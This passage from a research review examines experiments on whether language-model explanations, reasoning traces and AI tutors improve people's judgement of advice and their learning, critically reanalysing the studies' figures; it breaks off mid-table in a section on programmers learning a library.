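People might check advice more often if they didn't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two evidence documents behind buttons next to the system's advice. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and a certainty percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

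The experiment compared two kinds of explanation with a plain restatement of the verdict and certainty. One kind gave reasons for the verdict, and the other for the system's uncertainty. The second kind used a method from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that picks out passages that agree or conflict and has a language model describe how they affect its certainty. The researchers expected explaining uncertainty to reduce overreliance by drawing attention to weak points.

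The three groups did not differ significantly. They accepted 71% to 76% of the right verdicts and 32% to 39% of the wrong ones, a gap of 37 to 39 percentage points in each group.

One of the claims, that a windmill could turn until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build, illustrates a possible reason. The explanation of the verdict cited evidence that a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy within three years. Part of the explanation of the uncertainty was that the match between "expended to" in the evidence and "invested in building" in the claim reduced the system's certainty that the claim was false. This may be a faithful report of what influenced the model, but a reader learns nothing about windmills from it. Some participants found such explanations contradictory and confused.

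The plain percentage had more influence. People used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of those below it. But the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at each level, so the percentage couldn't help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. A certainty figure can help people judge advice only if the system is right more often when it reports more certainty.

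All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Of the people who got only the restatement, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. So the explanations partly replaced checking the evidence, but without a measurable loss of accuracy.

People accepted wrong verdicts about half as often as Kim and colleagues found, but the experiment can't show how much the evidence contributed to this, because everyone had it. The answer options may also have mattered, since choosing "do more research" is easier than committing to the opposite answer. The best sign of the evidence's value comes from the pilot sessions, in which the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. People often concentrated on the documents and ignored the system's verdicts and explanations. The researchers changed the question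 and added a five-minute limit to get people to consider the system.

### More persuasive wording, more visible agreement

If an explanation works mainly by persuasion, stronger wording should increase acceptance without improving judgement. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a set amount. They received advice from GPT-4o, a language model whose predictions were right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only its prediction. The rest also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

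The explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. These results are consistent with the formula for the first effect. If a system is right 70% of the time and people accept its advice 5 percentage points more often, whether right or wrong, their score rises by only 5 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect that difference.

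Marusich and colleagues predicted that accuracy would fall as the language became more persuasive, but it did not. An unplanned analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, though that result needs another test. Participants also found out after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn how far to trust the system. Most chatbot users don't get that information, and extreme language might do more harm without it.

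*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects more clearly. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model that had seen the photographs and the technical details. The advice was right for exactly 75% of the cars. Some people also saw an explanation, and some saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the details alone.

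Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people corrected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Since three-quarters of the advice was right, people's overall accuracy rose by

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 3 points.

The explanations led to a statistically significant improvement in decisions, but there was no reliable sign that people had become better at judging the advice. With a system that was right only a quarter of the time, the same two changes would have lowered accuracy by about half a point.

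Accepting more advice was a good idea for these participants. The four groups were right between 61.8% and 66.9% of the time, but accepting all the advice would have made them right 75% of the time. When people rejected advice, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one more than twice as often as they corrected a mistake. An explanation that only increases trust can therefore help if the system is more accurate than its users and they trust it too little. Simply stating the system's accuracy might do the same, though Mishra and colleagues did not test this.

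Showing the two separate conclusions raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered correction of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Decisions changed only for cars whose photographs and details led to the same conclusion. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more accurate when the two agreed, but people treated agreement as confirmation. This was understandable, because agreement between two sources is usually a good sign. Designers should check whether agreement predicts accuracy in their own system before they display it.

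### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

In the experiments so far, users could compare the explanations at least partly with outside knowledge. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what happens when people can't check an answer. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could partly follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the DeepSeek R1 model, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

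Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the raw reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why the answer might be correct and why it might be wrong. Another model wrote both kinds of explanation after R1 had answered.

Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught. The group with the raw trace had an accuracy of 60.4% and accepted 76.0% of the right answers, so it caught 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8% of the wrong ones.

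| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 7.6 points |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.6 points |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 12.4 points |
| Raw trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 20.8 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 20.8 points |

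The paper also gives a slightly different set of figures, in which people caught about 46% of wrong answers whether they saw the raw trace or only the answer.

The raw trace helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided explanation did: the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was the same with both. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the two-sided explanation truly helps people make the distinction. They accept that the trace led to the same accuracy, but argue that this was because people accepted more answers of both kinds. That can't explain the result, because when half of the answers are wrong, accepting more of both kinds in equal measure doesn't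 improve accuracy.

People with the two-sided explanation were more cautious than people with the trace, accepting about 8 percentage points fewer of both the right and the wrong answers. This caution is preferable if accepting a mistake is much worse than rejecting a good answer, as it might be with a drug dose, but it is a disadvantage if most answers are right. If the same rates held for a system with 90% accuracy, people with the trace would be right 73% of the time and people with the two-sided explanation 66%.

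Two other claims in the paper don't fit its numbers. Palod and colleagues say that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the bare answer did, but the summary of the trace also did both, by small margins. They also say that traces and one-sided explanations increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but that share was highest for the bare answer, at 47.3%.

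The sample is too small to rank the explanations. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between catching 53% and 47% is about six judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points on that difference and about 10 points on the improvement in accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4%. The true margins are probably wider, since each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these rates. The clearest differences in the table are the increases in right answers accepted, of 14 points with the one-sided explanation and 15 points with the raw trace. These are only slightly larger than their margins of about 13 points.

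Two-sided explanations still deserve a larger trial, because people who saw them accepted as many answers overall as people who saw only the answer (57.3%), but were better at choosing which to accept. In one example from the paper, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer were that someone might apply a symmetry rule wrongly or make a mistake in a later step. Warnings like these apply to almost any solution, so they make readers more careful with good and bad answers alike. Readers can tell the two apart only if the model finds an actual mistake in the bad ones. Researchers could measure how often that happens before they show the explanations to anyone.

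People again preferred the text that helped them less. They said the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the raw trace, even though a different model wrote the explanation and the trace was at least R1's own text. People had accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but they had judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

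### Making a trace readable

People find raw traces hard to read, so a better layout might make them more useful. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to divide R1's traces into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and to write a short summary of each phase. Their program shows the phases either as expandable blocks or as a timeline, and readers can open the original text from both.

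Eighteen people each read three traces, one as plain text and one in each layout. With the layouts, they wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text). They also found the task easier, but were not significantly faster. With plain text, their estimates of how much of the trace was checking were typically wrong by about 15 percentage points. The error almost disappeared with the layouts, but these displayed the share on screen, so people only had to read it.

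The layouts helped people understand the trace, but the study can't show whether they would help people judge an answer, because the problems were easy to check. One asked how many clips a girl sold in two months if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. In every condition, 16 or 17 of the 18 people judged the answer correctly, which left almost no room for improvement. Felder and colleagues also don't claim that the trace accurately describes the model's computation, and the second model can add mistakes when it labels and summarises the phases. A useful next experiment would test these layouts on Palod and colleagues' problems, half of them with wrong answers.

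### Which explanations improved people's judgement

The evidence is strongest for features that let people discover a mistake with little effort, such as a route drawn through a maze or a link to an accurate page that contradicts the answer. A contradiction within the text probably does this too. These features work only if people can understand what they find and have a reason to look. Making people decide before they see the advice can also reduce overreliance, but it takes effort and people dislike it.

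An explanation that only argues for the answer has a less certain effect. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues, and Palod and colleagues, such explanations raised acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice, so they may improve judgement slightly. But Warren and colleagues found no such gain, and Marusich and colleagues found signs of a loss. These explanations increase acceptance more reliably than they improve judgement. Whether the increase benefits the user depends on how accurate the system is and how much she already trusts it.

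Laboratory tasks differ from ordinary use in ways that affect these conclusions, and the most important difference is probably how often the advice is wrong. In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong, because researchers need enough mistakes to study. A person who thinks an assistant is wrong only 2% of the time has much less reason to check. In the maze example, the check would be worth 0.02 × $2 = 4 cents, so she wouldn't check even a drawn route at a cost of 10 cents. If a mistake could cost her $1,000, the same check would be worth $20. The behavior of participants who stand to lose 25 cents is therefore a poor guide to how a doctor or an accountant would behave in either situation.

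The main experiments with language models also gave participants a fixed response, while chatbot users can ask another question, search the web or consult a colleague. These checks could help them find a mistake, but the chatbot could also talk them out of their doubts. Most participants were members of the public working on unfamiliar material. Experts may notice errors that these participants would miss, as Wang and Yin's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar tasks suggests.

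In these experiments, the researchers know the right answer to every question in advance. Outside the laboratory, someone who asks an assistant whether to take a job or how to word a difficult letter may never find out whether the advice was right, so neither she nor a researcher can easily count her mistakes. The experiments are also short, usually 8 to 20 decisions in a single session. Over months, a user might learn which kinds of question her assistant gets wrong, or stop reading the explanations.

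## Experiments with tutors: when does an explanation help a student learn?

Researchers who study tutors usually end their experiments with a test that students take without help, instead of counting how often people accept advice. They can also compare students who read an explanation with students who produce their own.

### When students do the explaining

In 1989, Chi and colleagues suggested that students learn from worked examples in textbooks by explaining them to themselves, line by line. *Productive Dialog During Collaborative Problem Solving* (2008) includes a sample from a student studying a solution about a charged particle in an electric field. When she said she didn't fully understand something yet, the researchers counted the remark as self-explanation because she was checking her own understanding.

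According to *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021), successful learners tend to give themselves better explanations, but they may simply be better students. To find out whether explaining helps, researchers have to ask for explanations from students who would otherwise just read. In a 1994 study, Chi and colleagues had pupils explain each sentence of a passage on blood circulation. These pupils learned more than others who read the passage twice.

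Aleven and Koedinger (2002), in *An Effective Metacognitive Strategy*, tested the idea in classrooms with a geometry Cognitive Tutor, a program that guides students while they solve problems. In two experiments, some students had to explain their steps and others only had to solve the problems. The students who explained their steps learned with greater understanding. A comparable tutor for the price problem would ask the student for the size of the cut, 24, and the reason, which is that 24 is 20% of 120.

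Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined 69 results from 64 research reports in *Inducing Self-Explanation* and found that prompting students to explain raised their scores by 0.55 SD on average. If scores follow a bell curve, this would put the average prompted student ahead of about 71% of the comparison group. ZME Science (2018) reports that there were nearly 6,000 participants, and that students learned most from explaining things to themselves, less from a teacher's explanation, and least from no explanation. According to QIC-WD (2021), in advice on training child-welfare workers, self-explanation has this advantage when it supplements an initial lesson.

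Average effects differed widely between kinds of prompt. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, reports an average effect of 0.56 SD for prompts in the form of questions, based on 36 studies. Multiple-choice prompts had an effect of 0.24 SD in only two studies, too little evidence to distinguish it from zero. Prompts to conceptualise the material (0.87 SD) had about twice the effect of prompts to justify something (0.42 SD). The studies also differed in other ways, such as subject and age group, so the type of prompt may not explain the differences in effect. But *Student explanation in middle and secondary mathematics and statistics* (2025), a literature review, cites research in which students learned more in the long run from open-ended prompts.

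Open-ended prompts used to be difficult for software because a sentence in the student's own words is much harder to mark than a choice from a menu. Language models have made this marking easier. *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026) reports that self-explanation with a language model's support improved students' explanations on new calculus problems. This is promising, but better explanations don't necessarily mean that students solve more problems correctly.

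Most of the evidence that self-explanation helps learners comes from tests soon after the session, and there is much less evidence of benefits in ordinary mathematics lessons or after a delay. In *Are Self-explaining and Coached Problem Solving More Effective When Done by Pairs*, Hausmann, van de Sande and VanLehn (2008) pointed out that students often don't explain even when an instructor asks them to, and tested whether working with a partner would help. They also noticed a form of self-explanation new to them, in which students explained the differences between their own solution and the instructor's. To do this, a student needs only a correct solution to compare with her own.

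### Four kinds of feedback on a fence

Asher and colleagues tested whether explaining an error teaches more than showing the correct answer. They registered their predictions and analyses in advance and recruited 400 American adults online, after turning away 470 who could already solve the kind of problem used in the study. Participants practised on three problems about fences, received one of four randomly assigned kinds of feedback, and then took a test without help.

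In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides *x* and *y*. One of the sides of length *x* has a 10-foot gate, which needs no fencing. The task is to write an equation for the fencing. A yard without a gate would need 2*x* + 2*y* feet, and the gate saves 10 feet, so the answer is

2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

One participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500, which removes a whole side instead of 10 feet. The table shows what someone with this answer would see in each group. It also gives each group's average practice time and average score on three harder versions of the practice problems, such as a yard with a 12-foot gate and an 8-foot gate.

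| Feedback | What the person would see | Test score | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A message that the answer is wrong, with both equations | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| Generic explanation | The same, plus a prepared explanation of the correct equation and a labelled diagram | 48% | 6.8 minutes |
| Personalised explanation | All of the above, plus two or three sentences about this particular error | 42% | 7.3 minutes |
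| Guided questions | A chat that leads to the correct equation | 54% | 13.3 minutes |

A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the personalised explanations and conducted the chats. The participant who wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500 was in the group with guided questions. The model's first question was how much fencing the yard would need without a gate, and he answered correctly. Its next question was how the gate changed this, and he removed the whole side again. He wrote the correct equation when asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it. The model confirmed this and explained why. If a participant still hadn't found the equation after six replies, the model gave and explained it.

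People who got guided questions scored 9 percentage points, or 0.24 SD, above the average of the two groups that got explanations. The researchers had predicted no such advantage. The result barely reached statistical significance, and its 95% interval runs from almost zero to nearly half an SD. In the table, the guided group is 12 points ahead of the personalised-explanation group but only 6 points ahead of the generic-explanation group. The guided group had no detectable advantage on two further questions, one about a fence with a missing side, which the practice hadn't covered, and one that combined several features. The guided questions seem to have helped people with what they had practised but not with related skills.

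Personalised explanations did not improve on generic ones. The estimated difference was 6 points in favour of generic explanations, with a 95% interval from about 16 points favouring generic to 4 points favouring personalised. This form of personalisation is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit. But the personalised group also had to read the generic explanation, and the extra text may have been redundant or too much. Asher and colleagues did not test a short account of the error on its own.

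It is less clear whether explanations help more than the correct answer alone. The planned test compared people who saw only the answer with the other three groups combined and found no significant difference. People with generic explanations scored 7 points higher than the answer-only group, but with about 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points. These explanations may therefore have a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

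A student who sees only the correct answer may still learn why it is right. If she compares her answer, *x* + 2*y* = 500, with the correct one, 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500, she can see that she dropped an *x* and that the 10 belongs on its own, and she can work out why. Hausmann and colleagues noticed this form of self-explanation. Asher and colleagues also suggest that beginners can't make full use of a detailed explanation. That seems to conflict with the expertise reversal effect, in which full guidance helps beginners most. Both can be true if beginners need guidance in small steps, as the chat provided, rather than all at once. Prior knowledge made no detectable difference to how much any kind of feedback helped, but nearly everyone in the experiment was a beginner, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

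Participants' ratings were again a poor guide to what helped. On a six-point scale, people who got personalised explanations rated the feedback's helpfulness 4.77 on average, and those who saw only the correct answer rated it 4.18, but the two groups' test scores were almost the same. The group that got guided questions did give the highest rating and also had the highest test score.

### Was it the questions or the time?

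The guided group practised for nearly twice as long as the others, so the extra time may account for its advantage. People who saw only the correct answer took about 2¼ minutes per problem and could have done almost three more problems in the guided group's extra six and a half minutes, doubling their practice. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that the additional problems might have taught them as much as the guided questions did. They predict that guided questions would still teach more to people with large gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested this with equal practice time.

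In the guided group, the model's questions led people to the correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors. Each error a person resolved this way was associated with a test score 0.41 SD higher, even among people who had solved the same number of problems at the first attempt. This correlation would appear even if the questions taught nothing, because someone who can recover from an error with a few hints probably understood more to begin with than someone who can't.

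The guided group also tried each problem again after an error and received encouragement and feedback on each attempt, whereas the others moved on. If retrying helped, a simple program could let students retry until they were right, with no language model. If the questions helped, a teacher might be able to write them in advance for common errors. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving every group the same amount of time and letting one group retry without any questions.

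The experiment also doesn't show that explanations are useless, because the guided group got them too. Those students read why the equation was correct after they had found it or tried several times to find it. That order may matter more than what the explanation says, because a student who has just worked out that the gate takes up only part of the side knows which part of the explanation answers her question.

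People who got guided questions also found the session less frustrating than those who got explanations, by 0.39 SD, although their session took longer. Lower frustration may matter as much as a few points on a test for students who can close the program when they are annoyed.

### "Why am I delivered this hint?"

A tutor can also explain its own choices. *Toward Personalized XAI* reports adding explanations to the tutor after the pilot study in which nine students asked about hints. If a student often resets her problem and gets a hint to do this less, she can click "Why am I delivered this hint?" and open as many as six pages about how the tutor chose it.

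One page shows her scores. Each rule in the program describes a habit, such as frequent resetting, and has a weight. In the researchers' example, the rules typical of students who learned less have a total weight of 1,383, and the student's actions match rules with a combined weight of 432. Her score for that group is therefore

432 / 1,383 ≈ 0.31.

She matches none of the rules typical of students who learned more, so her score for that group is 0, and the program predicts that she will learn little. Another page ranks the possible hints. The hint to reset less comes first with 98 points, followed by a hint to use the button that solves the problem automatically less, with 87. These pages are faithful because they report the numbers that the program used, though the researchers left out parts of the method that would have taken too long to explain.

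The researchers compared 24 students who opened the explanations with 17 who used the program without them. Students with explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were more eager to have them again. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement each student achieved. For example, a student who goes from 40 to 70 on a 100-point test gains 30 of a possible 60 points, or 0.5. The average was 0.49 with explanations and 0.45 without, which is not a reliable difference.

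This comparison left out six students who could have opened the explanations but never did. Some said that the hints were clear enough or that they didn't want hints. The control group presumably included similar students, but nobody could identify and exclude them, so part of the difference in trust may come from who was left in each group.

The effect on learning seemed to depend on how conscientious students were. Less conscientious students learned more with explanations than without, while more conscientious students learned less. The researchers suggest that conscientious students follow hints anyway, whereas others need a reason. This makes sense, but they tested 11 characteristics separately. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%.

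Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, built on this result. They recruited only students who scored low on conscientiousness and on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought. Students low in need for cognition had paid less attention to the explanations in the earlier study. In the new version, the first page of the explanation opened along with the hint, and if students closed the explanation within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to stay. The control group had the original button.

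The change got students to look at the explanations for longer, an average of 34 seconds per hint compared with 7 in the control group. The message contributed little to this, since seven of the ten students who saw it closed the explanation anyway. Learning gains were 0.7 with the new version and 0.2 with the old one, a difference of 2.88 SD.

That effect is more than five times the average that Bisra and colleagues found for self-explanation, and half a minute of reading about rules and scores seems very unlikely to have produced it. The analysis included at most 36 students. The control group's gain of 0.2 was also far below the 0.45 that students without explanations achieved in the earlier study, so an unusually weak control group may account for part of the difference. The researchers had also made the hint more prominent in the new version by changing its size and colour, so students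 may have learned more because they noticed the hints. The study gives much stronger evidence that reluctant students will read an explanation if it opens by itself than that reading it helps them learn.

An explanation of this kind can improve a student's learning only indirectly, by persuading her to follow a useful hint or helping her recognise one that doesn't apply to her, because it doesn't teach the algorithm she is studying. A long, faithful account may not be the best way to do either. Bahel and colleagues cite a study by Hostetter and colleagues in which a tutor gave a one-sentence reason for following its suggestions, adapted to whether the student cared more about learning or about saving time. Students given these reasons learned more, but a student who disagrees with a hint still needs the true reason for it.

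### Trials of whole tutoring systems

Other researchers have tested complete tutors that combine explanations with questions, practice and feedback. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the mathematics platform Eedi, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools answered multiple-choice questions. After a wrong answer, one group read a prepared hint about the misconception behind their answer, while the others chatted with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats. In the rest, LearnLM, a language model trained for teaching, drafted the messages, and a human tutor checked every draft before the pupil saw it.

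| Share of pupils who answered correctly | Prepared hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question on the topic, including the repeat | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row shows an advantage of at least 25 points for tutoring over hints, but this is weak evidence of learning because the tutored pupils had just discussed the question with a tutor. The last row is a better test because pupils answered that question before getting any help with it. The advantage there is between 4.5 and 10 points.

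On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 points better after a chat with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the advantage is promising but not established. The result is for LearnLM working with supervisors, who sent 74.4% of its drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest. Many pupils worked with both kinds of tutor, and some tutors said they had learned new ways of explaining from LearnLM, which may have made the two kinds of chat more alike.

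The supervisors' edits show a weakness of guided questions. LearnLM had instructions to ask questions instead of giving the answer, and 44.3% of the edits changed the pace to avoid frustrating pupils. One tutor said LearnLM would ask a pupil who had found the answer to explore the reasons further, when the pupil only wanted to move on. The adults in Asher and colleagues' experiment were less frustrated by questions than by explanations, but their chat was designed to end once they had the right equation.

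*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as tutors without human supervision. The 2,383 participants took a practice version of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and then spent an hour with a language model, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos. They then took a second version of the test. Students who worked with a language model improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, which is between one and a half and two more correct answers out of 27.

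The difference between language models and human tutors was 0.58 points in favour of the humans. The researchers call the two equivalent because the 90% interval, from 2.18 points in favour of the humans to 1.03 in favour of the models, lies within a margin of 4.09 points that they considered negligible. That margin is generous, at two-thirds of the whole benefit of tutoring with a language model, but even at the end of the interval that most favours the humans, the difference is only about a third of that benefit. The researchers found the models equivalent to human tutors in the mathematics half of the test but could not establish this for the verbal half.

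### Why equal gains don't credit the explanations

Even if a language model teaches as well as a person, its explanations may not be the reason. Suppose that an hour of practice problems, with each answer marked right or wrong, raises a student's score by 6 points, and that explanations add half a point. Students who get both would gain 6.5 points with either a human tutor or a language model. They would also gain 6.5 if practice added half a point and explanations added 6. Comparing the two tutors therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from anything they both provide.

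The control group in StudentBench doesn't solve this problem, because it had neither practice nor explanations. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that no group practised alone. Their other results suggest that practice mattered. In mathematics, students who solved more practice problems correctly gained more, even after the researchers allowed for starting scores. Also, some models whose lesson plans and practice problems experts ranked low still taught as well as human tutors. Neither finding proves that practice was responsible, since the students who solved more problems may also have been more motivated. But if learning had depended mainly on the quality of the teaching materials, the experts' rankings should have matched the students' gains more closely.

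The trial with Eedi comes closer, because all its pupils answered the same kinds of question and those in the control group read a hint about their error. But tutoring also added questions, a chance to ask for clarification, more time on the problem and another person's attention, among other things. The Khanmigo trial also compared whole packages. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would have to give two groups the same problems, marks and time, but give explanations to only one group. The first three groups in Asher and colleagues' experiment almost meet this description, and among them the explanations added little or nothing that the test could detect.

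### What a tutor's explanation has to do

A contractor who asks an assistant about the fence needs only an explanation that lets him check the equation. A student may read the same explanation, agree with all of it and still be unable to write the equation for a fence with two gates. The explanation has worked for her only if she can later write 2*x* + 2*y* − 20 = 500 for gates of 12 and 8 feet without help.

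Unlike an assistant's explanation, a tutor's therefore has to leave some of the reasoning to the student. It usually works best after she has attempted the problem, when she has an error to compare it with. If she can ask for the answer first, she may skip the attempt. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot learned less mathematics. The tutor must also be ready to stop asking questions and tell her, as Asher and colleagues' program did after six replies.

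The tutor should also end with the kind of test Walton proposed. If the student again removes a whole side for a gate in a second problem, the tutor knows she hasn't understood, even if she found the explanation clear.

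## Experiments that test people after the assistant is removed

An explanation can help a person make a better decision without making her any better at the next one when she is alone. To measure both effects, researchers have some people work with AI and others without it, then test everyone without AI. The first stage shows how the AI affects people's performance while they use it, and the test shows how well they perform after it is removed.

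Results from the first stage, when people have the assistant, can mislead because they mix the person's ability with the system's. If a chatbot solves 90% of problems, a student who copies its answers scores 90% whether she could have solved 20% or 80% of them herself. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people's results on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they did later without it. In the final stage, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people chose whether to ask, so the slower solvers may have asked more often.

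### One model, two sets of instructions

Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomised the help that 839 high-school students in Turkey got while practising mathematics. One group used a plain chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, another used a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a control group practised without AI. All the students then took an exam without help.

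The plain chatbot raised students' scores during practice, but those students scored 0.19 SD below the control group on the exam. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had used the chatbot would be ahead of about 42% of the control group. Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group (−0.01 SD). Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, use the 0.18 SD difference between the two versions when they compare this trial with others.

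Both versions used the same model, so the harm came from how the chatbot helped rather than from AI as such. But the tutor had the teachers' hints and an instruction to withhold solutions, and the trial can't separate their effects. Students who used the tutor avoided the harm but learned no more than those who practiced without AI.

### The recommendation, the reasons, or both

Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn from an assistant's explanations while making decisions about nutrition. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions than they did without help, but they did not learn. When they saw only the explanation and had to reach the decision themselves, their decisions also improved, and they learned. Without a recommendation, people can't skip the explanation, because they have to work out what it implies.

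Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, suspected that the content of explanations was also at fault. Most systems justify their own choice and ignore the alternative the user has in mind. The researchers built an assistant that predicts this alternative. In one example, Natalie is 62, does little exercise, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A model trained on other people's choices predicts that a layperson would pick resistance training for her. The assistant recommends pilates and explains only how the two differ, saying that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation instead lists everything in favour of pilates, including its moderate intensity and indoor group setting.

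The analysis covered 628 American adults. Each chose exercises for 24 fictional people, working alone on the first five, with or without help on the next 14, and alone again on the last five. The assistant's advice was right in 10 of the 14 cases. The averages below account for how participants did on the first five.

| Help during the 14 decisions | Right choices with help | Right choices afterwards, alone |
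|---|---|---|
| None | About 31% | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, after making it | 57% | 43% |

The type of explanation made no apparent difference during the 14 decisions, so a study that stopped there would have missed its effect on the unassisted test. On that test, people who had seen the contrast with the predicted choice scored 8 percentage points (0.35 SD) higher than those who had seen one-sided explanations. The difference was statistically significant, though on a five-question test it amounts to less than half a question per person. People accepted 58% of the wrong advice with either type of explanation, so the contrast did not reduce overreliance.

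The comparison with people who had no help is less reliable. The researchers excluded participants who performed close to chance or kept picking the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI. These exclusions make every kind of help look better than it was, but they shouldn't favour one type of explanation over another, since the same rule applied to all of them.

It is also uncertain whether anticipating the person's mistake produced the benefit. In another group, the assistant compared its advice with a randomly chosen exercise, and people scored 41% afterwards. The 6-point gap between this group and the one with predicted choices was only marginally significant, so part of the benefit may come from weighing any two options. People who saw the advice compared with their actual choice did not score significantly higher than those given one-sided explanations, although this comparison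 should have worked best. They also felt less competent, perhaps because the assistant kept criticising the choices they had just made. Asher and colleagues likewise found no advantage in addressing each student's own error.

### Programmers learning a new library

In the experiments on nutrition and exercise, the researchers controlled what the AI gave out, but in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) let programmers use an ordinary coding assistant as they liked. The 52 participants had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the concepts behind the library.

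The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, or 0.74 SD. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, but the group with AI was not significantly faster. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the chatbot. The gap in scores was widest for questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

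Shen and Tamkin could review screen recordings from 25 of the programmers who used the AI chatbot. Of these, 21 asked it for an explanation at least once, and explanations were the most common kind of request. Shen and Tamkin used the recordings to sort 24 of the 25 by how they had used the chatbot.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
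| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
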